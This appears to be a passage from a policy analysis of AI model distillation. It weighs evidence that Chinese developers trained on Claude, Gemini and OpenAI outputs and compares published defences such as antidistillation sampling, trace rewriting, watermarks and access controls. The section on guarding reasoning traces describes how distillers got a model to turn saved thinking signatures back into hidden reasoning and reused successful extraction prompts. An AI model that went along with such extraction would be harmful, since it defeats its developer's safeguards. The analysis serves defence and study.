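The agencies single out one recent case, writing that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". Kimi K3 is among the most capable open models, so if its hacking ability came from Fable 5, this would be a direct example of distillation shortening the protection window.

The dates barely leave time for Moonshot to have trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about five weeks later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 around 10 June, and that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Anthropic later restored access, but Moonshot had considerably less than five weeks to query the model, unless it obtained transcripts from someone else.

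A few days might still have been enough to collect a useful dataset. At the average rate Anthropic recorded for Moonshot, 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have gathered a million in four days. Fine-tuning on them would take far less time than pretraining. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have done nearly all of its pretraining before Fable 5 appeared. Fable 5's outputs could therefore have improved Kimi K3's final behaviour, and perhaps supplied tasks for its reinforcement learning, but they can't have produced its base model.

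Anthropic's report gives the claim little support. It appeared about two days after the advisory and describes the campaigns Anthropic had detected since February as targeting its Opus models. In the relayed traffic from Moonshot, the "vast majority" of requests went to Opus. Anthropic knows more than anyone about who queried Fable 5, and it had a strong reason to publicise a theft of its most valuable public model. Both accounts could be true, because a minority of Moonshot's requests may have gone to Fable 5. But until dates or counts are published, the evidence that Moonshot distilled Opus is much better than the evidence that it distilled Fable 5.

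### China's denial and counter-accusation

The Chinese government first replied to the Kimi K3 allegation on 27 July, six weeks before the advisory. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked any evidence. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that some already lead the world.

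The argument from timing has some force for Fable 5 and Kimi K3, but not for Moonshot's other alleged teachers, many of which had been available for about a year. A developer can also add a new teacher's answers late in training, so a short interval limits how much a student can learn but doesn't rule out distillation.

The ministry responded to the advisory itself on 9 September. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and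 smears*.

Both Commerce Ministry statements deny the accusations and defend distillation as a normal technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models. The point about American companies is correct, as Inkling's use of Kimi K2.5 shows. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic bans its competitors from training on Claude's outputs and doesn't sell access in China. The ministry calls such regional bans unfair terms imposed by dominant companies, but even if they are unfair, the queries could still have taken place.

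Neither statement addresses Anthropic's claim that it traced accounts to particular researchers, or its claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude. The two companies should find the second claim easy to test, since they could show their customers which model answered them. Moonshot has denied distilling American models to build Kimi K3.

Calling the distillation theft also goes further than the technical evidence supports. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the February accusations within a long argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Opening accounts under false names is plainly deceptive, if Anthropic's report is accurate. Whether training on the answers is also theft is a legal question that cannot be settled with traffic records or model tests.

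### Models that name another developer's model

Anyone can look for signs of distillation in a model's answers, without access to account records. The simplest sign is an answer that misidentifies the model as a different one. In December 2024, soon after DeepSeek released V3, users found that its answers often identified it as ChatGPT, and many took this as proof that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs.

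Distillation can cause a model to misidentify itself, as it did when one of DeepSeek's own student models called itself DeepSeek-R1. Chatbot answers in ordinary web data can also cause this. A year before V3, users found that Google's Gemini sometimes claimed to be Baidu's chatbot Ernie when asked in Chinese, but few people concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

If DeepSeek or Moonshot sometimes forwarded customers' requests to Claude, a user of their services who received the reply "I am Claude" may have been talking to Claude. Only a test on downloaded weights can rule out this explanation. A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled from another model, because a careful distiller would remove the teacher's name from the training data.

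The value of any such sign depends on how much more often it occurs in distilled models than in others:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | distilled) / P(sign | not distilled)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of distilled models sometimes give the wrong name, and 40% of models trained only on the web and their own developer's data do too. The ratio of these rates is 1.5. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model was distilled should raise that to 60% after seeing it give the wrong name, which is far from proof.

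### Measures of similar style

Statistical comparisons of style use more of the text. In 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed 74.2% of R1's sampled answers to OpenAI's models. The classifiers had been trained to recognise only the styles of OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini and Llama, so they could tell which of these a text most resembled but could not identify a style as DeepSeek's own.

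Models can have a similar style for many reasons. Their developers may have trained them on the same web pages, the same public collections of GPT-4's answers, or the judgements of people who prefer the same kind of writing. A developer may also have distilled an open model that had itself learned from a closed one. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that style is what student models copy most easily, so even when similar style does result from distillation, it is weak evidence of how much ability the student gained.

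A change between two versions of the same model is more informative. After DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, Sam Paech, an Australian developer who builds tests for language models, compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. He found that the new version's were less like those of OpenAI's models and more like those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Both versions of R1 started from the same base model, so the shift must have come from something DeepSeek did later and can't easily be explained by old web pages in the pretraining data.

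DeepSeek could have obtained Gemini's outputs without querying Gemini, because by then anyone could download public sets of its reasoning, including the 59,000 examples that the s1 team had collected. Still, Paech's finding and the agencies' list both point to Gemini 2.5 as a teacher for DeepSeek, and R1-0528 is the first version released late enough to have been trained on its outputs. Paech's evidence is text, while the agencies presumably relied on account or intelligence records. DeepSeek more likely than not used some of Gemini's outputs for this version of R1, although neither source shows how much weaker the model would have been without them.

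## Experiments on altering or withholding a model's outputs

A company that suspects rivals of training on its model's answers can try to make those answers less useful for training. It can change the wording, hide the reasoning or refuse to discuss certain subjects. Paying customers receive the same answers, so the change has to reduce their usefulness for training much more than their usefulness to customers.

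Judging such an output-level protection requires the student's scores before distillation, after learning from the ordinary teacher, and after learning from the protected teacher. If the protected teacher leaves the student at its starting score, the protection has blocked the whole gain. If the student ends up below that score, the training has damaged it, and its developer will probably notice and discard the data. The teacher's scores with and without the protection show how much performance customers lose. Several of the experiments below don't report all of these scores clearly, and in others the student gained so little from the ordinary teacher that the protection had little to block.

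### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the teacher picks each token. It favours tokens that are already plausible outputs for the teacher but would make a student trained on them worse at a chosen task. The company doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it estimates the effect on a stand-in called the proxy student.

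Let θ be the proxy's weights, c the text so far and x a candidate for the next token. Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on the chosen task, for example a large set of mathematics problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. The penalty comes from five steps:

1. If the proxy trains on x for one step of size η, its weights move in the direction that makes x more likely: θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(x | c; θ). The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest.
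2. The harm done by that step is the change in loss: Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ). If Δ(x) is positive, training on x made the proxy worse.
3. The teacher should therefore favour tokens with a large Δ(x). Computing it directly would take a training step and a full run through the mathematics problems for every token in the vocabulary, again and again as the answer grows, which is far too slow.
4. As η shrinks towards zero, Δ(x)/η approaches the inner product ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(x | c; θ)⟩. This is large when the direction that makes x more likely also raises the loss. The first gradient, g = ∇ℓ(θ), doesn't depend on x, so the company can compute it once and store it.
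5. The same inner product is also the rate at which log p(x) changes when the weights move along g. The company can estimate that rate from two copies of the proxy that differ by a tiny amount ε: Δ̂(x) = [log p(x | c; θ + εg) − log p(x | c; θ)] / ε.

The copy with weights θ + εg is a proxy that has become very slightly worse at mathematics. Tokens that this copy finds more likely than the original does are the ones that would push a student in the same direction. Running each copy once gives the penalty for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then samples the next token with probability

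q(x) = (1/Z) exp(log p_T(x | c) / τ + λ Δ̂(x))

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

Suppose the teacher is about to link two steps of a calculation. With invented numbers and τ = 1, the adjustment works like this:

| Next token | Penalty term Δ̂ | Original probability | With λ = 1 | With λ = 2 |
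|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −0.5 | 60% | 36.5% | 14.5% |
| thus | +0.5 | 35% | 57.9% | 62.6% |
| piano | +4 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 19.6% |
| all others | 0 | 4.99% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

At the lower strength, the teacher model mostly replaces one sensible word with another, but at the higher strength, it outputs a nonsense word a fifth of the time, and that word would harm the student model.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, the latter two with 3 billion parameters each. They could push the student's accuracy below what it was before distillation while the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy dropped to 20%. The proxy and the student came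 from different model families, so the company doesn't need to guess the distiller's model exactly.

Few companies would accept the damage the method does to the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the same teacher. At the mildest of four settings, the teacher's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 53.8% on the harder problems, but from 88.9% to 38.6% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The protected traces contained about 600 repeated tokens on average, and about 59% of the text had no meaningful content. A distiller can recognise such traces and discard them or request new ones, and students trained after this kind of filtering did clearly better.

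### Retraining, rewriting and deleting

Later methods try to keep the text readable. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain the teacher's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Training rewards the layer for correct answers and for moving its probabilities away from those that proxy students would predict. In effect it minimises

L = L_answers − λ × D

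where L_answers is the ordinary loss on correct solutions and D is the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the proxies'. The second term applies only to tokens in the working, so the training has no direct reason to alter the final answer. It took only 100 steps, and a company could switch between the normal and the protected layer while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

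The changes below are in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter teacher protected using only GSM8K problems:

| Test | Teacher | Llama 1B student | Gemma 1B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC (school science questions) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The damage extended well beyond mathematics, while the teacher's performance barely dropped. However, Li and colleagues define the students' baseline in one place as the same student trained on the ordinary teacher's answers, and in another as the student before any distillation. Under the first definition, the table shows a lost benefit, and under the second, it shows damage to abilities the student already had. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and at about three times the default strength, the teacher's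 and student's scores both fell to nearly zero. Even at usable settings, the teacher's written reasoning contained many expressions of doubt and redundant checks, and in one rare case it mixed languages and made no sense.

Li and colleagues suggest that developers could also build the protection into open models before release. The protection sits in a single layer, which anyone with the weights could probably retrain, so it would need to be made tamper-resistant.

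In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) leave the teacher model unchanged and have a second model rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. In their strongest version, a third model proposes rewriting instructions, and the researchers score each one by how much accuracy proxy students lose when trained on the rewritten traces. The best instruction cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and stronger students lost more. Two attempts to counter the protection, paraphrasing the traces and training more heavily on the most informative steps, made the students perform even worse.

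The teacher also appeared to improve, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected its mistakes. gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A company protecting its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect this improvement, and the rewriting might introduce errors instead. A distiller in this experiment would also have done better to query gpt-oss-120b directly instead of the teacher.

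Hartman and colleagues delete sentences from the teacher's traces instead. Their method, TARS, measures the teacher's attention from later sentences to each earlier one to find "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. It first removes expressions of uncertainty, then plans and self-checks, and always keeps the problem statement and the final answer. Students did worse as TARS removed more sentences, and worse than after random deletions. Asking the teacher the same question several times and keeping the longest response didn't help the distiller.

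Because TARS edits a trace after the teacher has finished, the teacher's accuracy can't change. The reader still loses something, as ratings by a judge model for coherence, fluency and completeness indicate (higher is better):

| Protection | MATH: teacher accuracy (%) | MATH: rating | GSM8K: teacher accuracy (%) | GSM8K: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 4.62 | 88.9 | 4.89 |
| Antidistillation sampling, mildest | 53.8 | 4.44 | 38.6 | 3.04 |
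| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 40.2 | 2.97 | 11.4 | 1.35 |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences removed | 54.7 | 4.34 | 88.9 | 4.68 |
| TARS, up to 15 removed | 54.7 | 3.32 | 88.9 | 1.73 |
| TARS, up to 30 removed | 54.7 | 2.56 | 88.9 | 1.06 |

Teacher accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a protection reduces a model's usefulness to customers. A customer who wants only the answer would accept any of the TARS settings, but one who wants to follow or check the reasoning would find the strongest setting useless, particularly on short problems, where 30 sentences may be nearly the whole trace.

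### Nine protections compared in DistillGuard

The methods above come with tests by their own inventors, who used different students and baselines. Jiang tried to compare simpler protections on equal terms. In his DistillGuard experiments, the teacher answered the same 10,000 prompts once, a program altered the answers in one of nine ways, and a fresh copy of the student trained on each altered set. Jiang then calculated two ratios for each test. Distillation effectiveness measures how well the student still learns:

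DE = score of the student trained on protected answers / score of the student trained on ordinary answers

Distillation cost measures what customers lose:

DC = 1 − score of the teacher's protected answers / score of its ordinary answers

A good protection has a low DE and a DC near zero. The table gives the students' scores on mathematics (MATH-500), short Python functions (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench, rated from 1 to 10), with the DC averaged over all three:

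| Protection | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 68.4 | 94.5 | 8.04 | – |
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.030 |
| Substantial paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.034 |
| Complete rewrite | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 0.070 |
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.017 |
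| 15% wrong | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.052 |
| 30% wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.311 |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.046 |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.014 |

Of the 27 DE values, 26 lie between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception is mathematics with the reasoning removed, where DE is 31.4 / 67.8 = 0.46. Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a DC of 0.84, so it hurt customers more than it hurt the student. Deliberate errors made the students slightly worse at conversation but barely affected their mathematics or code. Paraphrasing gave no useful protection, and it broke enough of the teacher's code to lower its HumanEval+ score by about a tenth.

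Jiang concludes that most output-level protections are ineffective, but the first row of the table weakens that conclusion. The student scored 68.4% in mathematics before distillation and didn't improve by training on the ordinary answers. A protection that blocked every benefit of distillation would have left it at 68.4%, giving a DE of 1.01, which Jiang's measure can't distinguish from complete failure. The student's code score also fell slightly after ordinary distillation. The experiment shows that paraphrased answers do little harm to a capable student, but the results might have been different for a student with more to learn.

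The one large effect is weak evidence about closed services that hide their reasoning. Jiang ran the teacher with its private thinking mode off, so the "reasoning" he removed was the worked solution in the visible answer. For a mathematics question, his program returned only the final number or expression. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT don't see the private trace, but they normally get an explanation with the answer. Hiding a trace should therefore reduce a service's usefulness to customers far less than Jiang's removal did, and it leaves a distiller with far more to train on.

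The teacher's fall to 12.6% is odd, because the teacher had finished each solution before the program shortened it, and correct answers should have stayed correct. The program searched for markers such as "the answer is" or an equals sign, and it probably often picked out the wrong text. If it made the same mistakes on the training data, the student learned from many wrong answers as well as from answers without working, and missing reasoning explains only part of its fall to 31.4%.

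### What survives reinforcement learning

All these tests stop when distillation ends, but a developer building a serious model would usually continue with reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested whether protections still matter after reinforcement learning.

They first compared the two kinds of training on the same mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in percent:

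| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in every row, the reverse of what DeepSeek found with its 32-billion-parameter model. The teachers probably explain much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its student on 800,000 examples, many of them from a version of R1, whereas Javaheri and colleagues used Qwen teachers of no more than 14 billion parameters and one answer to each question. Their tests were also easier than AIME.

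Adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised the Qwen models' scores by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, but raised Gemma's and Llama's by more than six. The researchers explain this by measuring success over many attempts at a problem instead of one. Distillation increases the range of problems that a student solves at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable. A protection that leaves the student unreliable but still occasionally successful may therefore accomplish nothing, because later reinforcement learning makes it reliable.

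They tested this with antidistillation sampling. The low and mild settings cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% relative to its normal level, and the high setting cut it by 86%. The Llama student's starting scores differ from those in the previous table because the set-up was different:

| Student | Teacher's answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | none | 24.3 | 40.3 |
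| Qwen 0.5B | unprotected | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 0.5B | low protection | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 0.5B | mild protection | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 0.5B | high protection | 13.1 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3B | none | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3B | unprotected | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3B | low protection | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3B | mild protection | 14.0 | 21.4 |

The paper's title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is based on the Qwen results. Mild protection initially lowered the student's score by 7.3 points, and this loss disappeared after reinforcement learning. But the student that learned from unprotected answers finished only 0.3 points above the one that never distilled. Distillation had almost no lasting benefit even without protection, so it isn't surprising that protection made no lasting difference.

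The Llama student kept a 3.6-point benefit from distillation, but with low protection it finished 2 points below the student that skipped distillation, and with mild protection 2.9 points below. Javaheri and colleagues report this result in an appendix and acknowledge that the method can sometimes work, though they suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any company would give up a tenth of its model's accuracy, the smallest loss that had a noticeable effect.

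The results for the two students show that evaluations should include reinforcement learning, since it can erase a large early difference. They don't show that reinforcement learning generally defeats output-level protection, because all the students that went through both stages had 3 billion parameters or fewer, all the tasks were mathematical, and the researchers didn't try DOGe, trace rewriting or TARS. Ma and colleagues evaluated trace rewriting mainly with supervised fine-tuning. The rewritten traces hurt students far more than mild antidistillation sampling did, and it is unclear whether reinforcement learning would repair that much damage.

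### Hidden and summarised reasoning

In practice, companies use a simpler protection, giving customers the full final answer but only a summary of the reasoning trace. Customers who mainly want the answer lose little, although Hartman and colleagues warn that summaries can introduce errors and leave out important steps.

Javaheri and colleagues found that the summaries leaked enough information to train on. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. After distillation and reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries and final answers did about as well on the harder mathematics tests as students trained on full traces. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because they had no full traces from it. A control experiment without the summaries gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the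 information in them. The team informed the three companies before publishing.

In a version of the experiment with an open teacher, students trained on data based on summaries did worse than students trained on full traces immediately after distillation, but the difference almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. A small gap returned when the researchers repeated both stages with harder questions. On GSM8K, students distilled from GPT-5 mini and Gemini sometimes did worse with summaries than without them.

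This result changes how to read some of the earlier accusations. Google said it had protected Gemini's traces during a campaign of 100,000 prompts, so whoever ran the campaign would have received only summaries and answers. Those could still be useful training data, at least for a weak student. A student that solves fewer than a third of the test problems can learn from almost any sound outline of a solution. A frontier-scale student might need the details that a summary omits, but Javaheri and colleagues leave that question open. They still consider summarising worthwhile, partly because it hides memorised passwords that appear in a model's reasoning and partly because it makes distillers do extra work.

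### Watermarks that pass to students

A company that can't prevent distillation may still be able to detect it by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern, to its model's outputs. Some watermarks survive training, so a test can later find the pattern in a student model trained on those outputs. Ma and colleagues distinguish watermarks from fingerprints, which mark the model itself so that its owner can recognise a retrained copy, for example when somebody breaks an open model's licence.

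Their watermark is an arbitrary association between two terms, written as if one equalled the other. The rewriting model works it into 10% of the traces. To test a suspect model, the company sends prompts containing the first term and looks for the second in the replies. The results varied with the student and the number of test prompts:

| Student | Detected with 5 prompts | Detected with 20 prompts | False alarms with 20 prompts |
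|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Older watermarks did much worse. One, which replaced words with synonyms, raised false alarms at least 99% of the time with 20 prompts. Another, which made the teacher favour certain tokens, could not be detected in either Llama student.

Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of removing their watermark, but it remained detectable each time, and every attempt made the student worse at mathematics. In these tests the distiller used a single teacher and didn't know the watermark's wording. A developer that mixed several teachers' outputs with its own data, then did a long run of reinforcement learning, might dilute the watermark much more.

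A working watermark would be far better evidence than a model that gives the wrong name. With a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio is 50, compared with 1.5 in the earlier invented example. A positive test should therefore raise someone's confidence that a model was distilled from 50% to 98%. That calculation is optimistic, because the false-alarm rate comes from repeated tests on a few models, not from a large sample of developers' models. A positive result would also show only that the outputs reached the student, not how they got there.

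Detection doesn't lengthen the protection window directly. The company can test an open model only after its developer has released it, and by then anyone may have a copy. The threat of exposure might discourage some developers, particularly those that sell to foreign customers, but none of these experiments could test that.

### Whether useful outputs can always be trained on

Jiang and Javaheri et al. give similar reasons for doubting that output-level protection can ever work well. Distillation copies the relation between questions and good answers, and customers pay for good answers. A mathematician who wants a proof and a developer collecting proofs as training data can send an identical request, so the service can't withhold steps from the developer without also giving the mathematician a less useful proof. Competition adds to the problem because customers may move to a rival whose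 model is less protected and easier to use.

Jiang claims, more specifically, that a student model should learn about as much from a reworded output as from the original if the new version is correct and means the same thing. He presents this as a pattern in his results, not as a proof. His evidence is weak because his student model had nothing to gain in mathematics.

The best evidence against the claim is the trace-rewriting experiment. Students trained on the rewritten solutions did very badly, even though the solutions had correct answers and, according to Ma and colleagues, kept their meaning. A reader can skip unnecessary steps in a solution, but a student model learns to reproduce them. TARS depends on a similar difference. A customer may not miss the sentences in which the teacher decides to check its work, but a student may learn from them to check its own.

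Other researchers reject the assumption that a protection must either work or fail. According to Hartman and colleagues, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest with a student that adapts to the protection, and derives from this a new way of choosing the teacher's tokens. The approach makes sense only if a company can reduce an output's training value by more than it reduces the output's value to customers, even when the distiller adapts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depends on how many queries the distiller can make, how much data it has and what kind of access the service gives. Javaheri and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't consider any training after distillation.

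Hartman and colleagues also mention a 2026 method that exploits a distiller's need for a large and varied collection of answers, whereas a customer needs only one good answer. The method makes a model's random choices coincide when different accounts send similar prompts. Each customer sees a normal answer, but a distiller that spreads its queries over thousands of accounts collects less variety than it expects. If this works at scale, it would be an exception to the argument, since no individual answer gets worse.

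The argument from usefulness is more convincing for a teacher's other roles. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai used Claude to grade answers. A grade is only useful to an honest customer if it is correct, and reinforcement learning needs correct grades. A grade also contains no reasoning steps to rewrite or delete. The same applies to a well-made programming exercise with tests. All the experiments in this section test ways to protect answers that a student would copy, so these protections would hardly affect a developer that mainly used the teacher as a grader.

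Partial protection also has to delay the distiller. If it halved the value of each example, a distiller would need twice as many, which a company that can pretrain a large model could easily afford. A protection would lengthen the protection window only if it removed something that the distiller couldn't replace by buying more answers or running more reinforcement learning.

### The missing tests on dangerous tasks

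None of these six studies measured a dangerous capability. They used mathematics, short programs, conversation, and questions on science, common sense and general knowledge, so it is unknown whether any of the methods would make a student less useful for building a weapon or attacking a network.

Antidistillation sampling could be adapted for such a test. Savani and colleagues note that ℓ can measure almost any capability the company wants to influence. If a company based ℓ on questions about dangerous biology instead of school mathematics, the teacher would favour tokens that made a proxy worse at biology. This might affect ordinary customers less, because few of them ask about the subject. But students may gain dangerous ability through better general reasoning, as Anthropic claims, and a penalty aimed at biology might not prevent that.

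Reinforcement learning might also repair the damage more easily in some dangerous fields than in others. A program can check whether an attack on a test computer succeeded, so a developer could probably train away a protection's effect on hacking, as it can in mathematics. Laboratory procedures have no such check, so the protection might last longer there. But altered outputs would also be more hazardous for legitimate scientists, who need the procedure to be right. A developer can avoid giving anyone a subtly wrong answer by refusing requests outright, as Anthropic does with some hacking requests.

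## Access controls and government measures in practice

Companies also try to stop distillers from querying their models at all by blocking whole countries, checking customers' identities and banning accounts. Since April 2026, the American government has encouraged them to coordinate. These access controls depend on telling distillers from ordinary customers, but both pay for the same service and often send similar requests.

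### Finding coordinated accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. Distillers evade this restriction through proxy services known as "transfer stations", which forward their requests to Claude. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use login credentials stolen from real customers. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, according to Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

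In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. Help Net Security lists further signs from the advisory, including around-the-clock use and groups of accounts that behave alike.

Volume is a poor guide if a distiller has enough accounts. Anthropic's figures give these rough averages, which assume that the accounts in each network shared the work equally:

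| Developer | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Z.ai, cleaning up collected reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

A programmer's software agent can send hundreds of requests a day, so even Z.ai's accounts might have looked like those of busy customers, and Moonshot's would have looked nearly idle. Anthropic therefore has to find what the accounts have in common. Alibaba, for example, put the same instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic tries to trace a proxy network's traffic to one organisation and then act against all its accounts, instead of banning them one at a time.

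Companies can find more of these links by sharing internet addresses, domains and timing patterns, because rival distillers often use the same suppliers. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Tom's Hardware reports that the major Western developers pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with other companies but doesn't report how many campaigns this has exposed.

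Anthropic also requires some customers to verify their identity, for example when an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country. It bans those who fail. This makes false accounts harder to use, but a distiller using credentials stolen from a real company may be mistaken for that company.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. But distillers plan for bans. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts in reserve, and the agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

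### Guarding the reasoning trace

Companies have also tried to limit what a distiller can extract before they ban its accounts, and have concentrated on the hidden reasoning trace. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its trace, called a thinking signature, instead of the trace itself. When the conversation continues, the customer's software sends the signature back, and Anthropic's system uses it to look up the original reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited this in three steps, according to Anthropic:

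1. Save the signature from one of Claude's answers.
2. Start a new session that includes the signature.
3. Get Claude to convert it back into the full trace.

Anthropic has since restricted the movement of traces between conversations and accounts. With Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new programming accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers often used such edits to extract that reasoning.

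OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, traces the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced the reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

Both companies report that their newer protections work much better. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

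A distiller needs only one method that works repeatedly, so a low average success rate may give less protection than expected. Anthropic describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the developer reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked, an attacker would still have 24 working techniques, and the provider would have to find and block each one.

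Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence from real traffic that new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

Even a reduction of this size might leave enough to train on. If Alibaba could still collect a tenth of its earlier average of 1.6 million exchanges a day, and each one contained a usable trace, it would need 5 days to match the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. At a hundredth of the earlier average, it would need 50 days, though it could collect 1,000 examples, as in the s1 experiment, in an hour and a half. A 50-day delay is useful, but it is much shorter than a reader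 might expect from a 99% reduction, and a developer could prepare other parts of its model in the meantime.

The estimate also depends on what Anthropic can detect. If a distiller moved to accounts that Anthropic had not linked to it, Anthropic would measure less collection even if the distiller was collecting as much as before. Clubic notes that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques. The estimate covers only reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting final answers, summaries and grades. Javaheri and colleagues found that small student models learned nearly as much from summaries as from full traces.

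### What honest customers pay

Anthropic puts its system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a large service, this can still mean many wrongly blocked requests, and the share of blocks that are mistakes rises as distillers leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100 million requests a day. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers' requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everyone else's:

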